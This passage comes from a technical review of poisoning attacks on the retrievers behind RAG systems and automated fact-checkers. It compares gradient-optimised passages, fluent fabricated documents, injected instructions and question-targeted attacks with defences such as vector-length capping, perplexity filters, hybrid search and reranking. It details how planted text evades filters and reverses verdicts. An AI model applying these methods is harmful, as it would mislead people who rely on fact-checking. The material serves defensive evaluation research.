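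The same toy example shows how one passage can outrank good answers to different questions. A dot product grows with an embedding's length as well as with how closely it points towards the query. A genuine page at (0.9, 0.3) points exactly in the direction of the first query and scores 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 3. A planted passage at (3, 3) points about 27 degrees away from both queries but scores 12 for each.

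Real attacks exploit embedding length. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) found that passages optimised against the retriever Contriever had an average embedding length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for genuine passages. For Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted the attack much better, the averages were 70.87 for optimised passages and 65.65 for genuine ones.

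Capping the length of passage vectors is an effective defence. When Zhong and colleagues did this for Contriever, the attack's success rate fell from 99.4% to 0.6%. Without an attack, the share of questions for which the retriever found a correct passage fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. Attackers can't exploit vector length in retrievers that use cosine similarity, which compares only direction, but they can still exploit these retrievers in other ways.

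### How many unseen questions one passage reaches

Zhong and colleagues built their passages from 132,803 questions in Natural Questions and tested them on 3,452 others, with 2.7 million genuine passages in the corpus. They grouped similar questions and built one planted passage for each group. An attack succeeded if any planted passage reached the top 20. The last column gives Li and colleagues' results from re-running the original code with 50 passages.

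| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages | 50 passages, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever, further trained on web queries | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% | 24.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 7.0% |

DPR and ANCE, which were trained on matched questions and answers, were much harder to attack than Contriever, which was trained without them. With 500 planted passages, under 0.02% of the corpus, the attack succeeded on at least half of the test questions for every retriever.

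The re-run mostly agrees with the original, except for the second row. With one passage, Li and colleagues measured 48.4%, where the original paper gives 0.5%. They suspect a misprint and say the original researchers had not replied to their question about it. They also cut the time to make a passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, by computing one gradient for the mean of a batch of queries instead of one for each query.

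The passages also worked on other collections, including FEVER. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached Contriever's top 20 for 97.9% of FEVER claims, although the attacker had seen none of those claims and the passages made up only 0.0009% of the corpus. But this test used the most vulnerable retriever, and a verifier that reads only five texts would receive fewer of the planted passages.

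Li and colleagues also optimised passages to resemble the corpus itself, without using any queries. The planted passages made up 0.01% of two small collections, which is about one passage in the smaller collection of 8,674 texts. The attack reached more than 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever but had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

Su and colleagues propose approximate greedy gradient descent, which improves on HotFlip's search. HotFlip picks a random position in the passage and considers many replacements for that token, so it can waste steps on a position where no swap helps. The new method instead considers the few best replacements at every position. A single planted passage optimised this way reached the top 20 results of the retriever ANCE for 81% of test questions from Natural Questions, 15 percentage points more than with HotFlip.

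HotFlip's figure in this comparison was therefore about 66%, although Zhong and colleagues had measured 1.0% for one HotFlip passage on the same retriever and dataset. Su and colleagues used shorter passages and fewer steps, so better optimisation does not explain the difference. They tested against a random sample of 10,000 genuine passages instead of the full 2.7 million, which makes the top 20 far easier to reach. Their comparison between methods is fair, but the rates are a poor guide to results on a large corpus.

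### A known question, a known topic, or neither

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested how much the attacker's knowledge of the queries matters. Each of their planted passages begins with a fixed message, followed by 100 tokens optimised by their method, GASLITE. GASLITE changes several tokens per step and checks that the tokens stay the same when the passage is converted to text and back. Earlier methods often skipped that check, so the retriever could split the published text into different tokens from the ones the attacker had optimised. They planted passages among 8.8 million from MS MARCO and counted how often one reached the top ten results across nine retrievers.

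Ben-Tov and Sharif's simplest case, in which the attacker knows the exact question, is also relevant to PoisonedRAG, the attack by Zou and colleagues. PoisonedRAG's black-box variant copies the question into the planted document, and its white-box variant uses gradients instead. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the same two tactics, though with different planted messages. On average across the nine retrievers, passages that copied the question reached the top ten for 56% of questions, and passages made with the older gradient method of Zhong and colleagues did so for 76%. Copying beat that method on three of the nine retrievers. GASLITE passages ranked first every time.

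This comparison puts copying at a disadvantage, because the fixed message was a toxic statement unrelated to the question and never reached the top ten on its own. A fabricated article about the claim is already much closer to the query. *ADMIT* used no gradients, yet the retriever found 89% to 100% of its planted passages. Gradients can therefore improve retrieval only slightly when the attacker knows the claim.

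Gradient-based optimisation helps much more when the attacker knows only the topic. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight topics, such as Harry Potter, optimised passages on half of the queries about each, and tested them on the other half. Ten GASLITE passages, about one in a million of the corpus, reached the top ten results for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine retrievers. Filling the passages with sample queries mostly failed, except against Contriever.

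The attack was weak when the attacker did not know the topic. A hundred passages built from 25,000 assorted queries reached the top ten results for 5% to 20% of new queries on most retrievers. Zhong and colleagues' method stayed below 6%, and copying queries did not work.

Passages built from general web queries worked better on narrow collections, including SciFact. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest this is because varied queries cover many narrower subjects. SciFact's small size probably helped too.

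The retrievers differed widely in how vulnerable they were to GASLITE. Ben-Tov and Sharif also inserted the ideal embedding directly, without finding any text to match it. In the topic tests, GASLITE achieved most of the ideal embedding's success on every retriever, so the differences must come mainly from the retrievers and not from how well GASLITE searched. Retrievers were more vulnerable if they used dot products rather than cosine similarity, or if their embeddings crowded into a narrow range of directions.

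### From retrieval to a changed answer

A garbled passage does not by itself give a verifier a reason to choose one verdict over another. Its main effect should be to displace genuine evidence, and displacement accounted for only a small part of the damage in the FEVER experiments by Du and colleagues. If garbled passages fill the whole list of retrieved evidence, the verdict should be "not enough information", as it was for most successful attempts to hide evidence in the tests by Abdelnabi and Fritz.

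An attacker can put a readable falsehood at the start of an optimised passage, as in GASLITE, but this makes the passage harder to retrieve. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a conspiracy slogan at the start and optimised the rest, one passage reached Contriever's top 20 for 11.7% of questions, compared with 84.2% without the slogan. With ten passages, the rate fell from 98.1% to 59.6%.

Two newer methods aim to control the answer as well as the ranking. Joint-GCG uses gradients from both the retriever and the language model that writes the answer, so the attacker needs access to the internals of both. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) needs access only to the retriever's. It starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for the question and changes words to make it more similar to the question, rejecting changes that make the text too unnatural. A language model then adds a sentence containing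 the false answer.

Qian compared the methods on 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, with one planted document per question and a corpus of 361,000 passages. Llama 2, a small language model from 2023, answered the questions, and GPT-4 judged whether each response endorsed the false answer. The last three columns, on perplexity, filtering and human readers, are discussed below.

| Text | Reached top ten | False answer endorsed | Perplexity | Caught by filter | Flagged by people |
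|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine passages | – | – | 28 | under 5% | 7.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 72.3% | 38.4% | 847 | 94.2% | 83.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 48.2% | 413 | 78.6% | 56.7% |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 44.1% | 39 | 12.3% | – |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 62.8% | 156 | – | – |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 57.5% | 32 | 8.7% | 14.7% |

Joint-GCG changed the most answers, though its originally reported success rate was near 100% under different conditions. SilentRetrieval came second and produced much more natural text, but its success fell as the corpus grew. In a sampled test with 21 million passages, its documents reached the top ten for 74.2% of questions and changed 41.5% of the answers.

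The rates for endorsed answers are probably too high throughout. When Qian left out the sentence with the false answer, the passage still counted as a success for 21.3% of questions. A passage without the false answer is unlikely to have persuaded the model of it, so some "successes" probably had other causes, such as wrong answers that Llama 2 would have given anyway or a lenient judge. The method of Zhong and colleagues also cannot argue for an answer, yet it scored 38.4%. The ranking of the methods is more informative than the rates, but it comes from the developer of one of them, who re-implemented the others.

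He does not say which PoisonedRAG variant he used. A perplexity of 413 suggests the gradient-based one, since plain prose from a language model is unlikely to score that high. If so, the table has no row for an ordinary fabricated article.

### Perplexity filters and human readers

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from the beginning and gives a probability for each token in light of the ones before it. If a text has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

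perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 28 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens. If the three tokens in a phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 4.6. A jumbled phrase with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01 has a perplexity of about 464. A filter removes any passage whose perplexity is above a chosen limit.

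A filter that measures how predictable each word is can detect machine-optimised passages because the optimisation ignores grammar. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, separated their passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. Fluent fabricated documents pass the filter because a false sentence in good English is as predictable as a true one. Language models write by choosing likely words, so a document written by one may well score as more predictable than a genuine page full of names and figures.

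The filter also has to let through unusual genuine text. Qian set the limit at a score of 50. About 95% of genuine passages from Natural Questions scored below 48.6, so the filter would also remove nearly 5% of them, or up to about 18,000 from his corpus. It caught 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents, not much more than its false-alarm rate.

Ben-Tov and Sharif set the perplexity limit at the highest value of any genuine passage, so that the filter raised no false alarms. It still caught GASLITE's ordinary output. When they added naturalness to the optimisation goal, or shortened the optimised part, the attack kept most of its success despite the filter. Perplexity filtering therefore works well against attackers who do not expect it.

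Human readers broadly agreed with the filter. Qian had ten people with experience in language-processing research rate 600 documents, 150 of each kind. They flagged 83.3% of the passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method, 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's and 7.3% of the genuine ones. The difference between SilentRetrieval's passages and the genuine ones (22 documents against 11) is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064), but a larger study might well confirm it. In a smaller test, three volunteers who had edited Wikipedia thought 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages would survive a first review there, compared with 12% of Zhong and colleagues'.

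Plain fabrication can convince readers without any optimisation, as the expert ratings collected by Wan and colleagues showed.

Since fluent text defeats perplexity filters, some newer detectors rely on other signs. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that searches for words that strongly influence the model's answer and recur across several retrieved documents, as expected when an attacker has planted five documents to support one answer. In a balanced setting, the detector caught about 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches.

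But genuine sources also agree with one another. On 17 searches in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the detector's false-alarm rate was 39%. This is a problem for a fact-checker, which should look for agreement among independent sources. The detector also works only when the same words recur in several documents, so it is not suited to catching a single planted document.

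### Retrievers that the attacker cannot inspect

Passages optimised against one retriever almost never work on another. Zhong and colleagues measured success rates below 0.5% between Contriever and its further-trained version, and zero between unrelated retrievers. They also found no effect on BM25. Li and colleagues built passages against seven dense retrievers and tested each set on the others, and most success rates were 0.0%. They think this happens because each retriever represents tokens differently, so a sequence that exploits one retriever's vectors means little in another's.

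SilentRetrieval looks like an exception. Qian built the documents against Contriever and then tested them on five other retrieval systems, including two commercial ones. The documents reached the top ten for 64.7% of questions on average, ranging from 57.2% on Cohere's embeddings to 72.8% on DPR. They begin as genuine passages on the subject of the question and remain readable, which would explain why other retrievers also rank them highly.

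It is unclear how much the optimisation contributed. On Contriever, adding the false sentence to the genuine passage without optimising it first cut the retrieval rate to 38.2%. Qian did not report the same comparison for the other retrievers. If unoptimised documents did nearly as well on those, the 64.7% would be due more to relevant text than to optimisation that transfers between retrievers.

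Fluent documents written without access to a retriever can rank very well. *Few-Shot Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models* (2025) tests this on health questions, such as whether vitamin D cures COVID-19, for which human assessors had already labelled web documents as helpful or harmful. Language models wrote misleading documents for 49 questions, and four ranking models ranked them alongside the labelled ones. With the main method, the misleading documents outranked about 90% of the credible documents on average. The result was similar for all four rankers and for two writing models. A simpler method did as well or slightly better. Reversing the facts in a credible document was less effective, with the altered documents outranking 59% to 72% of the credible ones.

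These documents competed with at most 20 others per question, all of which the experimenters had selected. In practice, a document would have to enter the candidate list from a much larger collection before it could reach a reader. The rates show that the rankers prefer well-focused text to accurate text, but they can't be used to estimate how often a fabricated page would reach the top of a search engine's results.

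The paper also reports that GPT-4o, asked whether each document was adversarial, passed 83% of the main method's documents on the COVID-19 questions and 94% on the general medical ones. These high pass rates partly reflect failed attacks, since a detector should pass a document that contains no misinformation. GPT-4o judged that only 68% of the COVID-19 documents argued for the intended false position. With the other writing model, DeepSeek, only 31% did, and 98% passed. The simpler method's documents nearly always took the intended position, and fewer than half of them passed on the COVID-19 questions.

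### Which kind matters more for fact-checking

Fluent fabricated documents are a greater threat to a fact-checker than gradient-optimised passages. The claims people send for checking are usually public, often in widely copied wording, so an attacker can write a document that matches them without access to the retriever. The document can argue for a particular verdict, and the same text can work on several systems. To use a gradient-optimised passage, the attacker must first identify the retriever, and the result is usually a text that makes no argument and that a simple filter can remove.

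Optimised passages are more dangerous when a fact-checker uses a public retriever, as several AVeriTeC entrants did. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that MiniLM, one of the models they attacked, has more than 300 million downloads.

The other is an attack on a whole topic. The passages in *ADMIT* reached almost no claims other than the ones they targeted, whereas ten GASLITE passages could cover most queries about a subject on most retrievers. But those ten passages all carry the same message, which can hardly rebut dozens of specific claims. They could spread a general smear about a vaccine more easily than reverse the verdict on a claim about its side effects in one age group.

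Methods such as SilentRetrieval weaken the distinction between machine-optimised passages and fluent fabricated documents, because they use gradients and still produce readable text. But an optimised document that must stay readable and argue for an answer ranks highly for far fewer questions than a garbled one. When Qian optimised one document for five related questions instead of one, it reached the top ten for only 58.4% of them. An attacker who has to write a new document for each claim gains little from gradients when a language model can write one without them.

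## Comparisons of keyword, embedding and hybrid retrieval under poisoning

Designers of fact-checkers can't stop people from publishing false pages, but they can choose how the system searches. Most experiments so far have used one retriever and varied the planted text, so they don't show whether a different retriever would have kept that text out. A smaller group of studies, mostly from 2026, tests different retrievers against the same planted text.

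### What each scoring rule rewards

BM25 gives a document points for each claim word it contains. With a common setting, and for a document of average length, a word earns

weight × 2.2 × f / (f + 1.2)

where f is the number of times the word occurs and the weight is higher for words that are rare in the corpus. The first occurrence earns the word's full weight. The second raises this to 1.38 times the weight, the third to 1.57, and no amount of repetition takes it past 2.2. The weak point is that the formula takes no account of what the document says with those words. An attacker gains most by including every claim word, especially the rare ones, and gains a little more by repeating them.

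Dense retrieval does not depend on matching particular words, so a page on exactly the right subject scores well in almost any wording. An attacker who has a copy of the encoder can also use gradients to optimise a passage's retrieval score.

One example is the false claim that the founder of Acme, the invented company from the first section, was born in Spain. Two passages contain the genuine evidence, and a third is irrelevant but shares some words with the claim. The attacker adds a page that restates the claim with an invented detail. The illustrative values are word weights of 5 for "Acme", 4 for "founder", 2 for "Spain" and 1 for "born", and an embedding of (0.8, 0.6) for the claim.

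| Document | BM25 score | Embedding | Similarity to claim | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page restating the claim | 12 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.0333 |
| "Mira founded Acme" | 5 | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.0325 |
| "Acme opened an office in Spain" | 7 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 | 0.0323 |
| "Mira was born in Alder, a city in France" | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.0320 |

The planted page comes first in both lists, so any fusion rule that rewards higher positions also puts it first. The attacker didn't need to repeat any words. A page of the same length containing "Acme" a hundred times but none of the other claim words would score just under 11.

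### The same planted text on four retrievers

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran much the same test on 300 SciFact claims and 323 queries from NFCorpus, a collection of 3,633 documents about nutrition and health. For each query they planted up to five documents, each a copy of the query followed by an unrelated instruction from a standard test set. They searched with BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA, an older method that builds embeddings from patterns of words occurring together), a hybrid that merges the BM25 and LSA results by reciprocal-rank fusion, and BGE-small, a modern encoder.

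They used three measures. Target exposure is the share of queries for which at least one document planted for that query reaches the top ten. Evidence availability is the share for which the top ten includes at least one document that annotators judged relevant. nDCG@10 is a score from 0 to 1 for the ranking itself. Each relevant document in the top ten adds 1/log₂(position + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest possible total. If a claim has only one relevant abstract, moving it from first place to sixth lowers the score from 1 to 0.36.

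| Collection | Retriever | nDCG, clean | nDCG, five planted | Evidence in top ten, clean | Evidence in top ten, five planted | Target exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 80.0% | 74.0% | 100% |
| | LSA | 0.295 | 0.119 | 45.3% | 36.7% | 100% |
| | Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 66.3% | 54.7% | 100% |
| | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | – | – | 100% |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 67.8% | 61.9% | 87.6% |
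| | LSA | 0.221 | 0.131 | 56.3% | 49.8% | 82.4% |
| | Hybrid | 0.267 | 0.160 | 62.2% | 55.1% | 91.0% |
| | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | – | – | 98.8% |

When the poison was a copy of the claim, every retriever lost about 60% of its nDCG on SciFact and about 40% on NFCorpus, so the choice of retriever made almost no difference to the proportional loss.

The SciFact loss is close to what displacement alone would produce, since moving an abstract from first place to sixth lowers its score by 64%. Most of the genuine abstracts moved down the list but stayed on it. With BM25, 74% of claims still had genuine evidence in the top ten, compared with 80% before the attack. A verifier that reads the top ten texts would usually get some genuine evidence, but one that reads only the top five would probably get mostly planted text.

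On SciFact, the hybrid of BM25 and LSA lost more evidence (11.6 points) than BM25 (6.0) or LSA (8.6) alone. This is only weak evidence against hybrid search in general, because LSA retrieved poorly even on clean documents and made the hybrid perform worse than BM25. Sung and colleagues did not test a hybrid that included BGE-small.

A single planted document reached the hybrid retriever's top ten for every SciFact claim, and evidence availability fell only from 66.3% to 64.7%. The other four mainly displaced genuine abstracts, as extra documents did in the tests that varied the number planted.

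The unrelated text after the copied query affected the retrievers that use embeddings more than BM25, whose results barely changed. On NFCorpus, BGE-small's nDCG fell to 0.137 when the planted documents contained only the query and to 0.205 when they also contained the extra text. An encoder has to represent the whole document at once, so off-topic text dilutes the match. A fabricated article that stays on the subject of the claim would presumably weaken the match less.

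The retrievers differed more when the researchers planted documents for all the queries at once. These documents made up 22% of the enlarged SciFact collection and 31% of NFCorpus, and LSA returned many that were written for other queries. On NFCorpus, an average of 7.2 of LSA's top ten results were planted, compared with 5.5 for BM25, and the share of queries with any genuine evidence fell to 33% for LSA and 55% for BM25. Retrieval by meaning may therefore be more vulnerable when an attacker plants documents across a whole subject, because pages that support one false claim also resemble related claims.

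### How much of the claim the attacker must know

An attacker can copy a query only if they know its exact wording. Sung and colleagues also built planted documents from only two or four of the query's meaningful words, chosen at random. With five such documents per query, the hybrid's target exposure on SciFact was 51% for two words and 94% for four.

On NFCorpus the figures were 85% and 90%, but those queries contain only 2.5 meaningful words on average, so two words often revealed the whole query. The 162 SciFact claims with at least eight meaningful words are a better test of partial knowledge. For these, two words (a fifth of the claim) gave an exposure of 39.5%, and four words (two fifths) gave 89.5%.

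A topic and a couple of names may therefore be enough to get a document retrieved, though probably less often in a larger collection. SciFact is small, and few of its abstracts share four particular words with any given claim, whereas many genuine pages in a corpus of millions would share them.

The researchers also tried rejecting any document that contains nearly all the query's words, with rarer words counting for more. This rule catches copies of the query by design. On clean searches, it lowered nDCG only slightly on SciFact (from 0.465 to 0.440) but halved it on NFCorpus (from 0.267 to 0.134). The rule looks particularly unsuitable for fact-checking, because a page that debunks a claim usually quotes it. A second method, which reorders results to make them more varied, left exposure unchanged.

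### Embedding retrievers on well-covered questions

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared three dense retrievers but did not test BM25 or hybrid search. It measured answers as well as rankings. It also used two enlarged versions of each question set, with more texts that contain the correct answer, because most searches in the original Natural Questions collection returned only one such text in the top five.

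| Planted text | Genuine answers in corpus | Contriever | Contriever, further trained | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Original | 63% | 66% | 67% |
| | More | 12% | 18% | 17% |
| | Most | 3% | 8% | 5% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | Original | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| | More | 15% | 66% | 13% |
| | Most | 0% | 33% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | Original | 89% | 89% | 92% |
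| | More | 46% | 74% | 56% |
| | Most | 20% | 46% | 32% |

The figures are the shares of 100 questions for which GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's answer. On the original corpus, the three retrievers were about equally easy to attack. Adding true text reduced PoisonedRAG's success far more than changing the retriever did. The retrievers differed much only on the enlarged corpora, where the further-trained Contriever was the worst of the three. Comparing retrievers on a corpus with one true passage per question may therefore miss a real difference between them.

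Replacing cosine similarity with the dot product also made little difference on the original corpus. On the first enlarged corpus, it raised the success rate of the gradient method by Su and colleagues from 5% to 18% and that of CorruptRAG's first version from 13% to 46%. Both increases fit the earlier finding that attackers can benefit from a longer embedding vector under the dot product.

These enlarged corpora resemble the evidence on a claim that many sources have covered. The evidence on a claim in a data void is closer to the original corpus, where no dense retriever offered much protection.

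### Hybrid search against optimised text

Since gradient-optimised passages have no effect on BM25, adding BM25 to a vector search should weaken them. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) tested this on 67,941 posts from a computer security question-and-answer site. Each attack used a pair of documents containing harmful security advice, optimised against a vector search. Vector search ranked both documents in the top five in 19 of 50 attacks. A hybrid that added the vector and BM25 scores did so in none, even when the vector score made up 70% of the total. Adding query words to the documents did not help the attacker either.

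Thornton then optimised documents for vector similarity and word overlap together, and the hybrid returned both documents in all 25 attacks. The paper reports a success rate of only 20% to 44% because it counts an attack only if the documents also stay out of the results for most harmless queries. Staying out of those results makes an attack harder to notice but doesn't affect whether the verifier reads the planted text, so the relevant figure for a fact-checker is 100%. This test isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the joint attacks faced a sample of only 2,000 posts.

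The same condition explains the paper's claim that Wikipedia text resisted every attack. In 25 attacks on 2,000 FEVER articles, vector and hybrid search each returned both planted documents every time. The attacks failed only because the searches also returned those documents for harmless queries. The articles presumably contained little about bypassing logins, so the planted documents had almost no competition.

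The next table lists these results alongside those from earlier sections. Its rows use different measures and collections, so the useful comparison is between retrievers within a row.

| Planted text | Keyword search | Embedding search | Hybrid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the query (in top ten) | 88–100% | 82–100% | 91–100% |
| False answer restated ten times (in top ten, Wikipedia questions) | 97% | 49% | – |
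| Optimised against one encoder | No effect | 19–99%, depending on encoder (in top 20) | 0 of 50 pairs (in top five) |
| Optimised for words and embeddings together | – | – | 25 of 25 pairs (in top five) |

Keyword search degrades most when the planted text repeats the query's words, as the restated answers did in the experiment by Yikang Pan and colleagues. Embedding search degrades most when the attacker has the encoder. Neither method is safer than the other against a page that simply restates the claim, and merging them doesn't help.

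Results conflict for false rewrites of genuine passages. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, which used BM25, rewrites aimed at the questions more than halved the share of correct answers. *RAGuard* (2026) also planted rewrites made by a language model, on Natural Questions, and reports attack success rates of 0% to 1.1% with BM25 and 2.9% to 10.1% with dense retrieval. *RAGuard* attributes the low BM25 rates to the rewrites keeping most of the original keywords, and so hardly changing a keyword ranking, but the rewrites in the earlier experiment kept the keywords too. The number of copies (up to ten of each passage in the earlier experiment) and the attacker's knowledge of the question probably account for much of the disagreement. The *RAGuard* percentages are also uncertain, because each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that an attack could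 have affected, so a rate of 1.1% represents one or two questions.

### Splitting documents and reranking

Many search systems split documents into fixed-length chunks and rank the chunks, so a planted page may reach the retriever in pieces. A reranker then scores only the chunks the retriever returns. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four attacks on question answering, first with a dense retriever alone and then with chunking and reranking added. The table gives the attacks' success rates against GPT-4o on Natural Questions.

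| Attack | Retriever only | Chunking and reranking added |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 88% | 13% |
| The RAG Paradox, another black-box attack | 90% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% | 32% |
| Attack by Nie and colleagues | 93% | 92% |

The pattern held for six models and three question sets. The older attacks fell from 84–96% to 12–37%, while the new one stayed near 90%.

To explain the falls, Nie and colleagues compared the query's similarity to a document's best chunk with its similarity to the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, about twenty words, the best chunk kept roughly a third of the whole document's similarity for the older attacks and 81% for theirs. With chunks of 512 characters, it kept about 70% for the older attacks. A document shorter than 512 characters would stay in one chunk and keep all of its similarity, so most documents in this test must have been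 longer. Passages of at most 50 words, like those in *ADMIT*, should usually fit into one 512-character chunk and lose little similarity.

In the new attack, a language model writes a passage that states and supports the false answer. The passage is then adjusted using gradients so that each chunk makes sense alone, ranks well wherever the passage is split and scores highly with a reranker. The attacker needs models similar to the system's own, but not the system itself. With chunks of 128 characters, the attack succeeded 80% to 86% of the time when the system embedded each chunk separately and 70% to 77% when it embedded the whole document before splitting it. With chunks of 512 characters, both rates were around 90%.

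It is less clear which of these adjustments matters most. The paper's text describes the reranker term as the most important and reports a fall from 92% to 56% when it is removed, but its own table shows a larger fall, to 43%, when the term that keeps each chunk coherent is removed. The study covers only dense retrievers. Its most useful finding for fact-checking is that rerankers let through passages that address the question directly and completely in a few sentences. A fluent fabricated document about a single claim may have that form without any optimisation.

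Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, got a different result from reranking. They added manipulative text to product listings on a shopping site and counted how often the altered listings still reached each stage. Listings that had ranked tenth stayed in the top ten 77.0% of the time with BM25 and 82.8% with a dense retriever. Listings with fixed commands to the model stayed there least often, at 50.5% and 68.0%, apparently because the commands diluted the product description. Listings with persuasive text from a language model stayed most often. For two such attacks, the rate was about 90% with BM25 and at least 95% with the dense retriever.

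Their reranker was a language model that read and ordered the ten candidates. With the candidates held fixed, reranking raised the attacks' average success by 16.5 points, since the text that manipulated the final model also manipulated the reranker. The same model did both jobs, which favoured the attacker. Passing on only the top five results reduced the gain by 4.6 points. The rerankers that Nie and colleagues used score relevance and don't follow instructions, which may be why they filtered out more planted text.

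In the complete pipeline, the gradient-based attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. But they were optimized against the language model, not the retriever, so this result is weak evidence about passages built to be retrieved. The 200 queries used for BM25 and the 200 used for the dense retriever also had only 55 in common, so the six-point difference between the retrievers may partly reflect the choice of queries.

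### From a worse ranking to a wrong verdict

A planted document can rank first and still leave the answer unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CorruptRAG, planted one document for each question they used from Natural Questions. They recorded how often the document reached the top five results and how often each of four OpenAI models gave the false answer.

| Planted document | Reached top five | Gave the false answer |
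|---|---|---|
| Passage by Zhong and colleagues' method | 100% | 2–6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 99% | 52–69% |
| Injected instruction | 90% | 67–85% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 98% | 85–95% |

The first of these attacks is the strongest by a retrieval measure, but it hardly ever changed an answer. This supports the suspicion that Qian's much higher success rate for the same method is inflated. The injected instruction was retrieved least often but still beat PoisonedRAG.

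The results of Sung and colleagues, Thornton's comparison of hybrid and vector search, and the survival rates of Yin and colleagues all concern retrieval, so they do not show how often a fact-checker's verdict would change. On SciFact, with five planted documents per claim, the hybrid's top ten held both planted text and genuine evidence for 54.7% of claims, and planted text but no genuine evidence for 45.3%. But 33.7% of claims had no genuine evidence in the top ten even before the attack, so the planted documents pushed out all the genuine evidence for only about one claim in nine. For claims with both planted text and genuine evidence, the verdict would depend on how the verifier weighs a false document against a true one, and this experiment did not include a verifier.

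## Experiments on fact-checkers that split claims and search in steps

A fact-checker that splits a claim into questions searches separately for each one, so a planted document that closely matches the whole claim may match few of its searches. *Fact2Fiction* measures how much protection this gives by attacking two agentic verifiers, InFact and DEFAME, with existing methods and a new one designed for such systems.

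### How InFact and DEFAME split a claim

InFact, which won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, begins by writing a list of questions about the claim. A language model then writes search queries for each question and answers it from the results, and InFact bases its verdict on all the answers. DEFAME instead uses the evidence from each round of searching to decide what to search for next. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists accuracies of 72.4% for InFact and 70.5% for DEFAME on AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, with both running on GPT-4o.

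For example, a fact-checker might be given the claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attack like PoisonedRAG, which writes documents about the claim as a whole, might plant a text in which the actor's friends say that he wrote to Steve Jobs. A system that searches with the claim itself would probably retrieve this text and might accept it as evidence. An agentic verifier also searches for what kind of source first published the story. The planted text doesn't cover that, so the search returns genuine pages, which trace the letter to Scoopertino, a satirical site that invents news about Apple. This answer is enough to refute the claim, even if the planted text has led the system to wrong answers on other questions.

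Splitting should therefore lower both probabilities in the product from the first section. The planted document matches fewer searches, and when the system does retrieve it, genuine evidence can still answer some of the questions. But this works only if the attacker fails to anticipate the questions. An attacker who guesses that the system will search for the source of the Connery story can plant a text about that too.

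### An attack aimed at the questions

The *Fact2Fiction* attacker first submits the claim to the fact-checker and reads its verdict and justification. A language model then guesses the questions a fact-checker would ask, chooses a consistent set of false answers, and writes short texts to support them, writing more for the questions that seem most important. The attacker cannot see the system's internals but must be able to query it, which PoisonedRAG does not require.

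For each system, the researchers used only the AVeriTeC development claims that it had correctly labelled as supported or refuted. That left 269 claims for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for a simple system that searches once, using the whole claim. Each claim had its own store of about 823 genuine items. In the main tests, the attacker added about 8, 16, 33 or 66 texts per claim (1%, 2%, 4% or 8% of the number of genuine items). Every search returned five texts, and both the attacker and the systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. An attack counted as successful only if it reversed the verdict.

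| System | Attack | Reversed, 1% | Any wrong verdict, 1% | Planted share of evidence, 1% | Reversed, 8% | Any wrong verdict, 8% | Planted share of evidence, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| Simple | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 65.7% | 85.3% | 97.5% |
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 42.4% | 53.9% | 83.9% |
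| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8% | 53.6% | 24.7% | 45.3% | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0% | 65.3% | 25.4% | 59.9% | 77.0% | 82.7% |

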